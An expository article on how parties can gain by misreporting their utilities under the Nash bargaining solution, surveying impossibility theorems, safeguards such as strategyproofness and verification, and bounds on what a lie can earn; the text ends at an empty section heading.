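# Safeguards against misreported utilities in bargaining

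## Nash bargaining and the gain from misstating utilities

In a bargaining problem, several parties can all gain from an agreement but want different ones. The parties may be people, organizations or software agents, such as a union and an employer settling a wage or two governments settling a tariff. An arbitrator or a computer can resolve the problem by collecting each party's preferences as numbers and calculating a compromise. The best-known formula for this comes from the mathematician John Nash. Its results depend on numbers the parties supply themselves, and a party can often get a better agreement by supplying false ones. Economists and computer scientists have devised several safeguards against such misreporting, and judging them requires knowing what a party can gain by it.

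### The Nash solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) reduces bargaining to two elements. One is the set of outcomes the parties could agree on, including lotteries such as a coin toss between two agreements. The other is the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing.

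A *utility function* represents a party's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, so that the party always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose a party assigns 0 to disagreement and 1 to its favorite agreement. If it is indifferent between a middling agreement for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the favorite and a 30 percent chance of disagreement, the middling agreement has utility 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, because if u describes a party's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a.

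Take two parties, A and B, with utilities u_A and u_B and disagreement utilities d_A and d_B. The *Nash solution* is the outcome x that maximizes

(u_A(x) − d_A) × (u_B(x) − d_B)

among the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. Nash reached the product by way of four requirements, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out with a proof. The outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other available outcome is better for one party and worse for none. Parties in identical positions must get identical utilities. The choice of zero and unit must make no difference. And if some outcomes that nobody was going to choose drop off the table, the agreement must stay where it was. Only the product rule meets all four.

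Nash's own illustration has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter nine goods and have no money.

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The product is largest when Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. These two gains can't be compared to tell who did better. If Jack had stated all his values in a unit one tenth the size, his gain would be 50, and the same swap would still maximize the product.

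### Why a ranking is not enough

A party gains nothing by multiplying all its utilities by ten, because the Nash solution depends only on their relative spacing. Economists call a ranking of outcomes *ordinal* information. A utility function adds *cardinal* information, which is how strong one preference is relative to another, as inferred from attitudes to risk, and the Nash solution needs this as well.

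*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two parties must choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and has a loss of x², the second wants 1 and has a loss of (1 − x)², and disagreement gives each a loss of 1. The Nash solution is x = 1/2. If the first party's loss is replaced with x⁴, its ranking of the possible numbers stays the same, but the solution moves to about 0.6, further from the 0 it wants. Gupta and colleagues proved that no procedure that uses only the direction in which each party would most like to move can find the Nash solution in every problem of this kind. They add that such distortions can also arise unintentionally when someone fits numerical utilities to a record of comparisons, as developers do when they train AI models on human feedback.

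Nash's original model excluded deliberate distortion because it assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Distortion becomes a problem when an arbitrator uses the solution to recommend an agreement and has to ask the bargainers for their utilities.

### Dividing one unit

A and B are dividing one unit of something they both want. A gets the share x and has utility x^a; B gets 1 − x and has utility (1 − x)^b. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The exponents lie between 0 and 1, and a lower exponent means more aversion to risk. With a = 1/2, A would accept a guaranteed quarter of the unit instead of a 50% chance of getting all of it. With a = 1, A is risk-neutral and cares only about the expected share.

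The Nash solution maximizes x^a (1 − x)^b. Taking logarithms turns this into a ln x + b ln(1 − x), and setting the derivative to zero gives a/x = b/(1 − x), so that

x = a/(a + b).

Suppose that a is truly 1/2 and b is truly 1. If both parties are honest, A gets 1/3. If A claims a = 1, A gets 1/2. The lie raises A's true utility from about 0.58 to about 0.71 and reduces B's share from 2/3 to 1/2. The parties still divide the whole unit, so the lie transfers part of it from B to A without wasting any.

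Kıbrıs applies the same numbers to a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it. He also computes the outcome under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Under this rule, an honest candidate gets a tariff of 0.38 and one that feigns risk neutrality again gets 1/2, so the candidate still gains from misreporting, but less than under the Nash rule.

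The usual explanation for why boldness helps a bargainer is that a cautious party fears a breakdown and will concede more to avoid it. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, make this more exact. The tougher of two bargainers is the one whose utility has the higher elasticity at the solution, that is, whose utility rises by the larger percentage when the bargainer's share rises by one percent. For a utility function x^a, the elasticity is a. They also show that a party can be more risk-averse than another over almost all gambles and still be the tougher bargainer, provided it is less averse to gambles that include breakdown or something nearly as bad. A party that misreports its utility therefore doesn't need to appear bold about gambles in general.

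A cannot do better still by claiming a = 2. The formula would give A a share of 2/3, but it does not hold for exponents above 1, because a party with such an exponent likes gambling and the available agreements include gambles. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that when two risk-lovers divide a dollar, the Nash solution is a coin toss for the whole dollar. The solution is the same when A claims to love risk and B is risk-neutral. A's true utility from that coin toss is only 0.5, less than A would have got by reporting honestly.

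A's best lie here is a = 1, so long as everyone knows that A prefers more to less and is indifferent between a share of zero and disagreement. Under those conditions, a risk-neutral B always expects at least half. If B expected less, shifting a little probability toward B taking everything would raise the Nash product.

### Risk, ranking and disagreement

A reports the ranking of outcomes truthfully and misstates only A's attitude to risk. This is the only possible lie when the ranking is public knowledge, as in a tariff negotiation where one side plainly wants a higher rate and the other a lower one.

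Where the ranking is private, a party can misstate that too. In the Bill and Jack example, if Jack claims that his knife is worth 6 to him when it is really worth 2, he appears to rank it above the book, reversing his true order. The Nash solution then becomes a smaller trade of Bill's book, whip and bat for Jack's pen and toy. Jack's true gain rises from 5 to 6 and Bill's falls from 12 to 8. This time the misstatement wastes some of the possible gain, because it keeps the knife with Jack, who values it less than Bill does. If Bill gave the same four goods as in the original trade for the pen, the toy and a coin toss for the knife, Jack would still gain 6 and Bill would gain 9.

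Such lies can work even when strength of preference plays no part. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) studies the allocation of objects by lottery among people who consider each object either acceptable (utility 1) or worthless (utility 0). In one of its examples, a participant raises their true utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting which objects are acceptable.

A party can also lie about how bad disagreement would be. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) reports that under the best-known solutions, a party's payoff rises when its own disagreement payoff rises and everything else stays the same. Suppose two risk-neutral parties are dividing one unit and A claims an outside offer worth d. The Nash solution then maximizes (x − d)(1 − x), where x is A's share, and gives A (1 + d)/2. Inventing an offer worth 0.2 therefore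 raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.6. But A can lose the deal by claiming too much. If B has a real alternative worth 0.3 and A invents one worth 0.8, no division appears to satisfy both and the deal falls through. A third party might be able to check factual claims, such as whether the outside offer exists, but claims about feelings, such as how much A would mind walking away, are much harder to check.

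### When it pays to look cautious

The advice to seem bold holds for agreements whose results are certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that it can fail when an agreement is a lottery that may leave a party worse off than disagreement would. A cautious party then needs better terms before it will accept the risk.

Suppose two firms each hold a small broadcasting licence. They may exchange the pair for one large licence, which only one firm can hold, and they cannot pay each other. The only possible agreements are lotteries for the large licence, in which the loser gets nothing. On a scale from 0 for no licence to 1 for the large one, each firm truly values its small licence at 0.3, so it would trade it for any chance above 30 percent of getting the large one. If firm A wins with probability p, the Nash solution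 maximizes (p − 0.3)(0.7 − p), so p is 1/2. Now suppose firm A pretends to be more cautious and says it would not trade for less than a 50 percent chance. In this example, that is the same as exaggerating the value of disagreement, because firm A keeps its small licence if there is no deal. The product becomes (p − 0.5)(0.7 − p), and A's chance of winning rises to 0.6.

Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, separate two effects that explain the reversal. Greater risk aversion weakens a party's bargaining position, which helps the opponent. It also changes the surplus, which is how much better off the two parties together are with an agreement than without one. For the family of utility functions they study, the opponent always benefits if the agreement is riskless. If the agreement is very risky and the more risk-averse party's fallback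 is safe, the surplus shrinks, possibly by enough to leave the opponent worse off.

Whether a party gains by misstating its risk aversion depends on the bargaining procedure as well as the stakes. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, analyzed a contest in which two parties make opening demands and then either stand firm or concede. Although agreements in his model are riskless, less risk-averse parties can benefit from passing as more risk-averse, the opposite of what the Nash solution implies. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments and found support for the predictions that risk aversion hurts in ordinary bargaining but need not hurt when an agreement could turn out worse than disagreement. They cautioned that the effects might be modest at the payoffs they used. A safeguard that distrusts only claims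 of low risk aversion would therefore guard against the wrong misstatement in some problems.

### How much a liar can obtain

The gains so far have been moderate, but Stuart Armstrong argued on the forum LessWrong that they can be as large as the situation permits. He first proved, in *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, that some profitable lie always exists. The proof considers any rule that is efficient and treats symmetric problems symmetrically, and supposes for contradiction that lying never benefits the liar. Each outcome below is a pair of utilities, with X's first.

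In one problem the pure outcomes are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). Symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose (0.95, 0.95). If Y claims that this outcome gives it only 0.4, the efficient outcomes appear to run from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and then to (1, 0). Every point on the first stretch except (0.95, 0.4) would actually give Y more than 0.95. So if lying never benefits a player, the rule must choose a point on the second stretch, from (0.95, 0.4) to (1, 0).

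In another problem the outcomes are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and the rule must yield (0.55, 0.55). But X can overstate its utilities for the last two outcomes as 0.6 and 0.95, which makes the declared numbers the same as those produced by Y's lie. The rule must then choose a point on the same stretch as before, where X's true utility is at least 0.6, so X gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

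That establishes a gain but not its size. The stronger argument has three premises. First, the rule depends only on the disagreement point and the declared utilities. Second, X is honest, and Y knows X's utilities and the available outcomes. Third, Y may declare any utility function, and nobody can challenge it. Call an outcome *admissible* if Y could declare some utility function that, given X's honest one, would make the rule select that outcome. Y can then get its favorite admissible outcome by declaring the function that leads to it.

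The conclusion follows almost from the definitions, so its force depends on how many outcomes are admissible. For the Nash solution, as Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, explains, the answer is every pure outcome that X prefers to disagreement. Y picks the one it wants and declares all the others to be worse than no deal. X ends up barely better off than with no agreement, and may believe the bargain was fair. An outsider who fixes what happens after disagreement does not prevent this, because Y can still lie about how the other outcomes compare with it. (If both parties lie in this way, the usual result is no deal.)

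The lie may have to be extreme. Suppose X is risk-neutral and Y wants 99 percent of a divisible unit. If Y declares smaller shares to be only slightly worse than no deal, the Nash solution is a lottery that often gives X the whole unit. To get 99 percent for certain, Y must declare a share of zero to be at least 98 times as far below no deal as the 99 percent share is above it, and a half share to be at least 48 times as far below. In the mildest declaration that works, Y claims to be risk-neutral and to have an outside offer worth 98 percent of the unit. If the unit is money, hardly anyone would believe this without seeing the offer. Such a claim is easier to believe about a complicated package, such as a treaty or a custody arrangement, because outsiders cannot tell which clauses a party would refuse to live with. The argument is therefore strongest where preferences are hardest to observe.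 It also depends on Y knowing more about X's preferences than X knows about Y's, since Y must know X's limits well enough to avoid asking for something X would reject.

Armstrong suggests four responses. First, the parties can adopt a rule that is hard to exploit, such as a lottery that picks one party to decide alone. This shrinks the set of admissible outcomes, and he considers it defeatist because it gives up most of the gains from trade. Second, the parties can try to discover one another's true utilities by inspecting an agent's code, history or reactions, and refuse to deal with anyone who resists. Third, a party can hide its own utilities so that a liar cannot tailor a false utility function to them. Fourth, a party can bargain among many others at once, since a false utility function tailored to one opponent may fail against the rest.

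## What it means to resist manipulation, and what has been proved impossible

Armstrong first responded to profitable lying by adopting a rule that is hard to exploit. Economists define such a rule in two standard ways, and several theorems limit which other desirable properties it can have.

### Two definitions

A rule f takes the parties' reports and returns an outcome, which may be a lottery. Write f(u_i, u_−i) for the result when party i reports the utility function u_i and the others report u_−i. The rule is *strategyproof* if, for every party i, every true utility function u_i, every false one v_i and every combination of reports u_−i,

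u_i(f(u_i, u_−i)) ≥ u_i(f(v_i, u_−i)).

If the rule f returns a lottery, u_i is party i's expected utility. Under a strategyproof rule, a party does not need to find out what the others want or will report, because reporting its own utilities honestly is a best reply to any reports they make.

*Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires only that honesty be best on average. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) uses a version in which each party knows its own utility function and has probabilistic beliefs about everyone else's. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty gives each party at least as much expected utility as any lie, provided the others are honest. Every strategyproof rule meets this condition, but some rules that meet it are not strategyproof.

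Suppose two colleagues are sharing a pot of either tea or coffee, and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other prefers tea. They get tea if they name the same drink and coffee if they name different ones. A colleague who prefers tea has a 60 percent chance of getting it by saying so and a 40 percent chance by lying. The figures are the same for a colleague who prefers coffee, so the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible. But if one of them learns that the other will ask for coffee, that colleague can guarantee their preferred drink by lying. The rule therefore doesn't protect against the liar in Armstrong's argument, who knows the opponent's utilities.

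### How honesty differs from invariance

The Nash solution ignores the zero and unit of each party's utility function. Abebe, Cole and colleagues give an example in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, with n people and n houses that are allocated at random if the people disagree. Everyone prefers house 1 and is indifferent among the rest. The Nash solution then gives each person an equal chance of house 1, however much they want it, so exaggerating that desire has no effect. This protection fails when some outcomes lie between a party's best and worst, because the party can misstate how good they are relative to those two. A's claim to be risk-neutral in the division of one unit was a lie of this kind.

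Ordinal invariance is a stronger property because it makes any lie that preserves the ranking useless, but people can still gain by lying about the ranking itself. For example, suppose an election uses only the voters' rankings, chooses the candidate with the most first places, and breaks ties alphabetically. Two voters put Ann first, two put Bob first, and the fifth ranks Cat first, Bob second and Ann last. If everyone is honest, Ann wins the tie. If the fifth voter falsely ranks Bob first, Bob wins, and that voter gets a result they prefer.

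When each bargainer's full ranking of the outcomes, including disagreement, is public, an ordinally invariant rule is also strategyproof, because any lie about utilities that fits the ranking leaves the result unchanged.

A rule can also be strategyproof without being ordinally invariant. For example, a rule could choose between outcome y for certain and a coin toss between x and z by picking whichever has the higher expected utility according to A's report alone. A can never gain by lying. But if A assigns 1 to x and 0 to z, the result depends on whether A values y at more or less than 0.5, which can't be determined from A's ranking of the outcomes.

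The result in this example switches abruptly as the value of y passes 0.5. In *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) proved that any incentive compatible voting rule that satisfies a continuity condition must be ordinal, meaning that it uses only how each voter ranks the options. Broadly, a rule that responds gradually to strength of preference gives the parties a reason to misstate how strong their preferences are, as the Nash formula did in the division of one unit.

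### Choosing one outcome for everyone

The best-known limit is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975. It covers rules that involve no chance and pick a single outcome, when at least three outcomes can win and the parties may have any rankings. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed party always gets its favorite. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possible outcomes, and an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof in that case.

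Gibbard derived this from a more general result about procedures of any form, including those in which participants bid or negotiate instead of declaring their preferences. Only trivial procedures always give every participant a *dominant strategy*, a move that is best whatever the others do. Asking participants to send some cleverer form of message instead of declaring their utilities therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

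The Nash solution can select a lottery, so a theorem about rules without chance does not cover it. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers procedures that use chance, assuming finitely many outcomes, players and strategies. If every player always has a dominant strategy, the procedure amounts to drawing lots among simpler procedures of two types. In a *unilateral* procedure, only one player can influence the result. In a *duple*, the result must be one of two outcomes fixed in advance. For example, a coin toss might determine whether A chooses from a menu or everyone votes between two proposals.

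Most of these mixtures are unattractive because they can fail to choose an outcome that everyone likes best. *Unanimity* requires a rule to choose such an outcome with certainty. Gibbard had already shown in 1977 that, among rules that use only rankings, *random dictatorships* are the only ones that satisfy both unanimity and strategyproofness. In a random dictatorship, each party has a fixed chance of being drawn, and the party drawn gets its favorite outcome. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends this result to rules that draw a set of outcomes instead of a single one.

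Asking parties for utilities as well as rankings doesn't help, as the economist Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. It assumes that there are at least three outcomes, that each party has a unique favorite but may otherwise have any utility function, and that parties compare lotteries by expected utility. Under those conditions, a rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Such a rule ignores everything in a party's report except the favorite.

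The Nash solution respects unanimity and is not a random dictatorship, so on these premises some party can sometimes gain by misreporting its utilities. The alternative, a random dictatorship, can be very wasteful. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favorite but all rank the same option second. A random dictatorship never selects that option, although it is the obvious compromise.

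The impossibility is stronger in bargaining, because a party can refuse any agreement that leaves it below the disagreement point. If B's favorite outcome is no deal, any chance that A will choose something else leaves B worse off than disagreement, and the same is true with A and B reversed. Since a random dictatorship must give somebody a chance to decide, no rule satisfying Hylland's premises can be strategyproof, unanimous and individually rational.

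Kikuchi and Koriyama found that Bayesian incentive compatibility is no easier to achieve if one also demands *ex ante* efficiency. A rule is *ex ante* efficient if no other rule would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's, judged before the parties learn their own preferences. This is more demanding than efficiency in each case. For example, a majority vote between two proposals never picks one that everybody likes less, but it lets two people with a slight preference outvote one who cares intensely. Before knowing which side they will be on, all three might prefer a rule that takes intensity into account.

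Their theorem covers two or more parties and two or more outcomes, excludes payments, and assumes a continuous probability distribution in which every combination of utilities is possible. Under these conditions, an ex ante efficient rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if it is dictatorial. This is because an ex ante efficient rule must maximize a weighted sum of the reported utilities, with fixed weights. Unless one party has all the weight, some party has a positive weight of at most half. That party does better by reporting the highest possible value for its favorite outcome and the lowest possible value for its least favorite, whatever the true values are. The Nash solution maximizes a product rather than a fixed weighted sum, so it isn't ex ante efficient. Under the theorem's conditions, any ex ante efficient replacement would still be open to misreporting unless it were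 dictatorial.

### Assigning goods and trading

The theorems on collective choice assume that any party may care about any feature of the outcome. When people are dividing private goods, each may care only about what they receive, which rules out many of the preferences those proofs rely on. Impossibility results remain even under this restriction.

*On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems* (Zhou, 1990) shows that when objects are assigned by lottery, one to each person, no rule for three or more people is strategyproof, efficient and *symmetric*. A rule is symmetric if people who submit the same report get the same expected utility. The impossibility depends on requiring symmetry. If people choose in a fixed order, nobody gains by lying and the result is efficient when everyone has a strict ranking, but whoever chooses last may get nothing of value. Abebe and colleagues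 point out that the Nash solution is efficient and symmetric, so no strategyproof rule can implement it in this setting.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, allowed payments and required only Bayesian incentive compatibility. They considered a seller who owns an object that a buyer may want. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, the two values are statistically independent, and either could be higher. They proved that without an outside subsidy, no rule can be Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational and always efficient.

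Keeping both traders honest can take more money than trade creates. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An efficient rule transfers the object whenever the buyer's value b is above the seller's, so a buyer with value b trades with probability b. Because buyers can understate their values, the rule keeps them honest only if their expected profit rises with b at a rate equal to their chance of trading. That profit must be at least zero at b = 0, so it must be at least b²/2 for a buyer with value b, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected profit must average at least 1/6. The two profits must therefore total at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates an average gain of only 1/6.

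The theorem also assumes *quasi-linear* utility, meaning that a party's total utility is its value for the object plus its money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that without this assumption, efficient trade is possible in some natural examples.

### Dividing a budget: a proof in two steps

The result closest to the Nash solution concerns a shared budget. Each voter approves some projects, and a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects they approve. *Positive share* is the minimal fairness requirement that every voter's utility be greater than zero. In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) present their 2021 theorem that no strategyproof and efficient rule guarantees positive share when there are at least six voters and four projects. The budget can be money, time or probability. If it is probability, the rule chooses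 a lottery over the projects.

The general proof works through 386 combinations of ballots, which the researchers found with a computer. A much shorter argument is enough for rules that treat all voters alike and all projects alike. Take five voters with these true preferences:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Park |
| 2 | Park, pool |
| 3 | Park, theater |
| 4 | Library, pool |
| 5 | Park, library |

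Swapping the names of the library and the pool swaps voter 2's ballot with voter 5's and leaves the other ballots unchanged, so the rule must give the library and the pool equal shares. Voter 4 approves only these two, so positive share requires their equal shares to be above zero. Voter 5 doesn't approve the pool, so voter 5's utility is less than 1.

Now let voter 5 falsely report approving the library and the theater. Swapping the pool and the theater exchanges the ballots of voters 2 and 3 and those of voters 4 and 5, so these two projects must get equal shares. If each got a positive amount, moving the pool's money to the park and the theater's money to the library would benefit voter 1 and leave the declared utilities of the other four unchanged, so an efficient rule must give the pool and the theater nothing. The whole budget goes to the park and the library, the two projects that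 voter 5 really approves, so the lie raises voter 5's utility to 1.

A safeguard aimed only at exaggerated intensity would not have stopped voter 5, who lied only about which projects were acceptable.

Brandl and colleagues compare three rules that each satisfy two of the requirements. Putting the whole budget on the most approved project is efficient and strategyproof, but it can leave some voters with nothing. Under the *conditional utilitarian rule*, each voter controls an equal share of the budget, which goes to the projects with the most overall support among those the voter approves. This rule is fair and strategyproof but can be inefficient. The Nash rule is fair and efficient, but voters can sometimes gain by lying.

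### Which premise to give up

Safeguards against misreporting differ mainly in which premise of these theorems they abandon. Seven premises matter most for bargaining.

Honesty is easier to secure if the arbitrator can rule out some of the preferences the parties might have, but not every such restriction is useful in bargaining. In *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) found attractive strategyproof rules for elections that always have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote between the two. When two people bargain, a majority means both of them, so a Condorcet winner exists only if they already agree on the best outcome. Dutta and colleagues studied a different restriction, under which each party is either indifferent between two outcomes or has a preference of at least some minimum strength.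 This allows rules other than random dictatorship, but as the minimum shrinks toward zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship. The most useful restriction for bargaining is that the parties' rankings of the outcomes are publicly known, because the arbitrator can then use a solution based only on rankings.

The theorems on collective choice and on assigning goods also exclude payments. In an auction, a bidder who exaggerates may have to pay for it, which can make honesty the best strategy. Payments are unsuitable for many disputes, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result shows that they don't guarantee efficient trade even where the parties accept them. Abebe and colleagues discuss a substitute for payments in which the rule sometimes withholds goods, so that a party loses something by making claims.

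Each theorem concerns a single decision. If the same parties face many similar decisions, an arbitrator can limit how often each of them may claim to care strongly, so that a party who makes a false claim now has one fewer to make truthfully later. In a 2007 result cited by Kikuchi and Koriyama, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that linking many independent copies of a decision can come close to any ex ante efficient result.

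In these models, a party can also declare any utility function without penalty or any need to act on it. The remedy is to infer preferences from behavior that itself has consequences for the party. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies Gibbard's 1978 theorem to a robot that learns what several people want from their demonstrations. It avoids the theorem's impossibility result by having people demonstrate through work that benefits them directly, so that anyone who fakes a preference does worse at their own work.

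The rule also has no evidence apart from the reports. An auditor who can check a claimed outside offer, or inspect a software agent's code, rules out some lies. The check need not be perfect. Fickinger and colleagues mention models of *partial verification*, in which a system detects a lie only when it is far enough from the truth.

A rule is strategyproof only if no one can gain anything by lying, but an arbitrator may be content to keep such gains small. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves that when the Nash rule is used to divide a budget, no voter can more than double their utility by lying. One possible safeguard is therefore to keep the Nash solution and accept a limited amount of manipulation.

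The last premise is full efficiency. Giving it up allows rules that choose at random or discard part of the gains, and the loss ranges from trivial to severe. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag, 2025) studies trades that must give the buyer and the seller the same fraction of the most each could expect from an honest mechanism. Suppose the seller has no use for the object and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Full efficiency with an honest buyer then requires a price of zero, which leaves the seller with no profit. A fixed price of 0.2 gives each side 64 percent of its maximum and preserves 96 percent of the total gains. The paper proves that, for less favorable distributions of the buyer's value, the most a fair and honest mechanism can guarantee is half of the gains an honest mechanism could achieve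 without the fairness requirement.

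## Keeping the Nash solution and limiting what a lie can earn

An arbitrator can also keep the Nash solution and tolerate some lying. Whether this is acceptable depends on the outcome when all the parties lie and on how much any one of them can gain by lying.

### When both parties lie

Suppose A and B are again dividing one unit. A is risk-averse, with utility √x for a share x, and B is risk-neutral. Honest reports give A a third. Now suppose both may lie, but each must report a concave utility function, meaning one that shows no liking for gambles. Each party then does best to claim risk neutrality, the least risk-averse report allowed, whatever the other reports. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) credits this result to Yakar Kannai's 1977 work and to *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979). Both parties therefore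 claim to be risk-neutral, and each gets half.

The result assumes that everyone wants more of a single good, that getting none of it is the same as disagreement, and that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. It favors the more cautious party, who has more room to exaggerate their tolerance for risk, whereas B is risk-neutral and has nothing to misstate. Many people would call an equal split fair, but an arbitrator who chose the Nash solution because it responds to attitudes to risk ends up with a split that doesn't depend on them.

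Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, lifts the ban on risk-loving reports because no one can enforce it when the parties bargain without an arbitrator. In his model, if the two reports together make gambling look better than dividing the goods, a coin toss decides who gets everything. His worked example has two goods but reduces to the same numbers as the example of A and B. It has many *equilibria*, pairs of reports from which neither party can gain by changing its own, and A's share across them ranges from 1/4 to 1/2.

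The range follows because the Nash solution always gives each of two parties at least half of its declared maximum, a property Gómez traces to the economist Joel Sobel. If B declares a utility function that reaches half its maximum only at a share of 3/4, A can either get at most 1/4 or force the coin toss, and A's true utility is 1/2 either way. If A commits first and claims risk neutrality, B can do no better than half. The advantage therefore goes to whoever can commit to a report first.

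### When there are several goods

When there are several goods and each party's ranking of them is private, a party can also lie about which goods it prefers, and no single report is best against everything the other might say. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) showed that when two parties must report concave utility functions, certain market outcomes are equilibria of the lying game under the Nash solution and several others. Such an outcome arises when the parties have equal budgets and the goods are priced so that the parties' purchases add up to exactly the available supply.

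Suppose A and B are dividing a barrel of wine and a wheel of cheese. A's true utility from a share w of the wine and a share c of the cheese is (w²c)^(1/3), and B's is (wc²)^(1/3). If the prices are equal and so are the budgets, A buys two thirds of the wine and one third of the cheese, and B buys the rest.

In the lying game, both parties declare that the barrel and the wheel are worth the same to them, so each declares a utility of w + c. Many divisions tie, and both parties name the market division as the tiebreaker. A can't do better by changing its report. The Nash solution guarantees B half of its declared maximum of 2, so A can get only bundles with w + c of at most 1. Those are the bundles A could buy in the market, and A already has its favorite among them. The same holds for B.

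Kıbrıs extended this to parties who start with goods of their own, to more than two parties and to public goods. For more than two parties, he assumed that everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Under that assumption, whenever the parties declare a fixed value per unit of each good and nobody can gain by changing their report, the result is a market allocation. An arbitrator could therefore insist on reports of this form. Without that restriction, other equilibria can arise, and some are inefficient. The parties also have to settle on matching lies, which is hard when they don't know each other's preferences.

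Because the budgets are equal, neither party prefers the other's bundle. Attitudes to risk again don't affect the outcome, so a cautious party does better than it would if both were honest.

### How much one voter can gain

The *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which a party can multiply its utility by misreporting, over all possible preferences and reports. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. Unlike an equilibrium, which describes the misreports that parties settle on if they predict each other correctly, the ratio doesn't depend on the parties making correct predictions.

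Aziz and colleagues calculated this ratio for rules that divide a budget among projects, the setting in which Brandl and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule is both efficient and minimally fair. The Nash rule has a ratio of 2. The following example with six residents, from a family of examples in their paper, shows how a voter profits from lying.

| Resident | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Park, theater, museum |
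| 2 | Park, library, museum |
| 3 | Park, library, theater |
| 4 | Pool, library, theater, museum |
| 5 and 6 | Pool |

If everyone is honest, the Nash rule gives half the budget to the park and half to the pool, and every resident has a utility of 1/2. Resident 4 can leave the pool off the ballot and let residents 5 and 6 pay for it. The pool then gets 1/3 and the other four projects get 1/6 each. Resident 4's true utility rises to 5/6, a factor of about 1.67, while residents 5 and 6 fall to 1/3. In larger versions of the example, the factor can get arbitrarily close to 2.

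No lie can more than double the liar's true utility. The proof has three steps. Let n be the number of voters, p the Nash division when everyone is honest, and q the division after voter i lies.

If p is the Nash division and r is any other division, the ratios u_j(r)/u_j(p) add up to at most n over all n voters. If the sum were higher, moving the budget slightly from p toward r would raise the product of utilities, which p already maximizes.

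Next, a lie can do only limited damage to the other voters. Let r now be the division that the other n − 1 voters would get if voter i stayed away. By the first step, applied to the utilities declared after the lie, those voters' ratios u_j(r)/u_j(q) add up to at most n, because the liar's own ratio cannot be negative. Their average is therefore at most n/(n − 1), so their product is at most (n/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is always less than e, about 2.72. Since r gives the others the highest possible product of utilities, the lie cannot reduce that product by a factor of e or more from what it would have been had voter i been honest.

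Finally, if the product of the others' utilities falls by a factor of less than e, their ratios u_j(q)/u_j(p) add up to more than n − 2. The ratios of all n voters add up to at most n, so the liar's ratio is less than 2.

This argument holds for any non-negative, concave utility functions, not only for approval ballots, so voters may also report how much they like each project. Aziz and colleagues also show that no group of voters can more than double every member's utility by coordinating their lies.

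### Rival rules and typical gains

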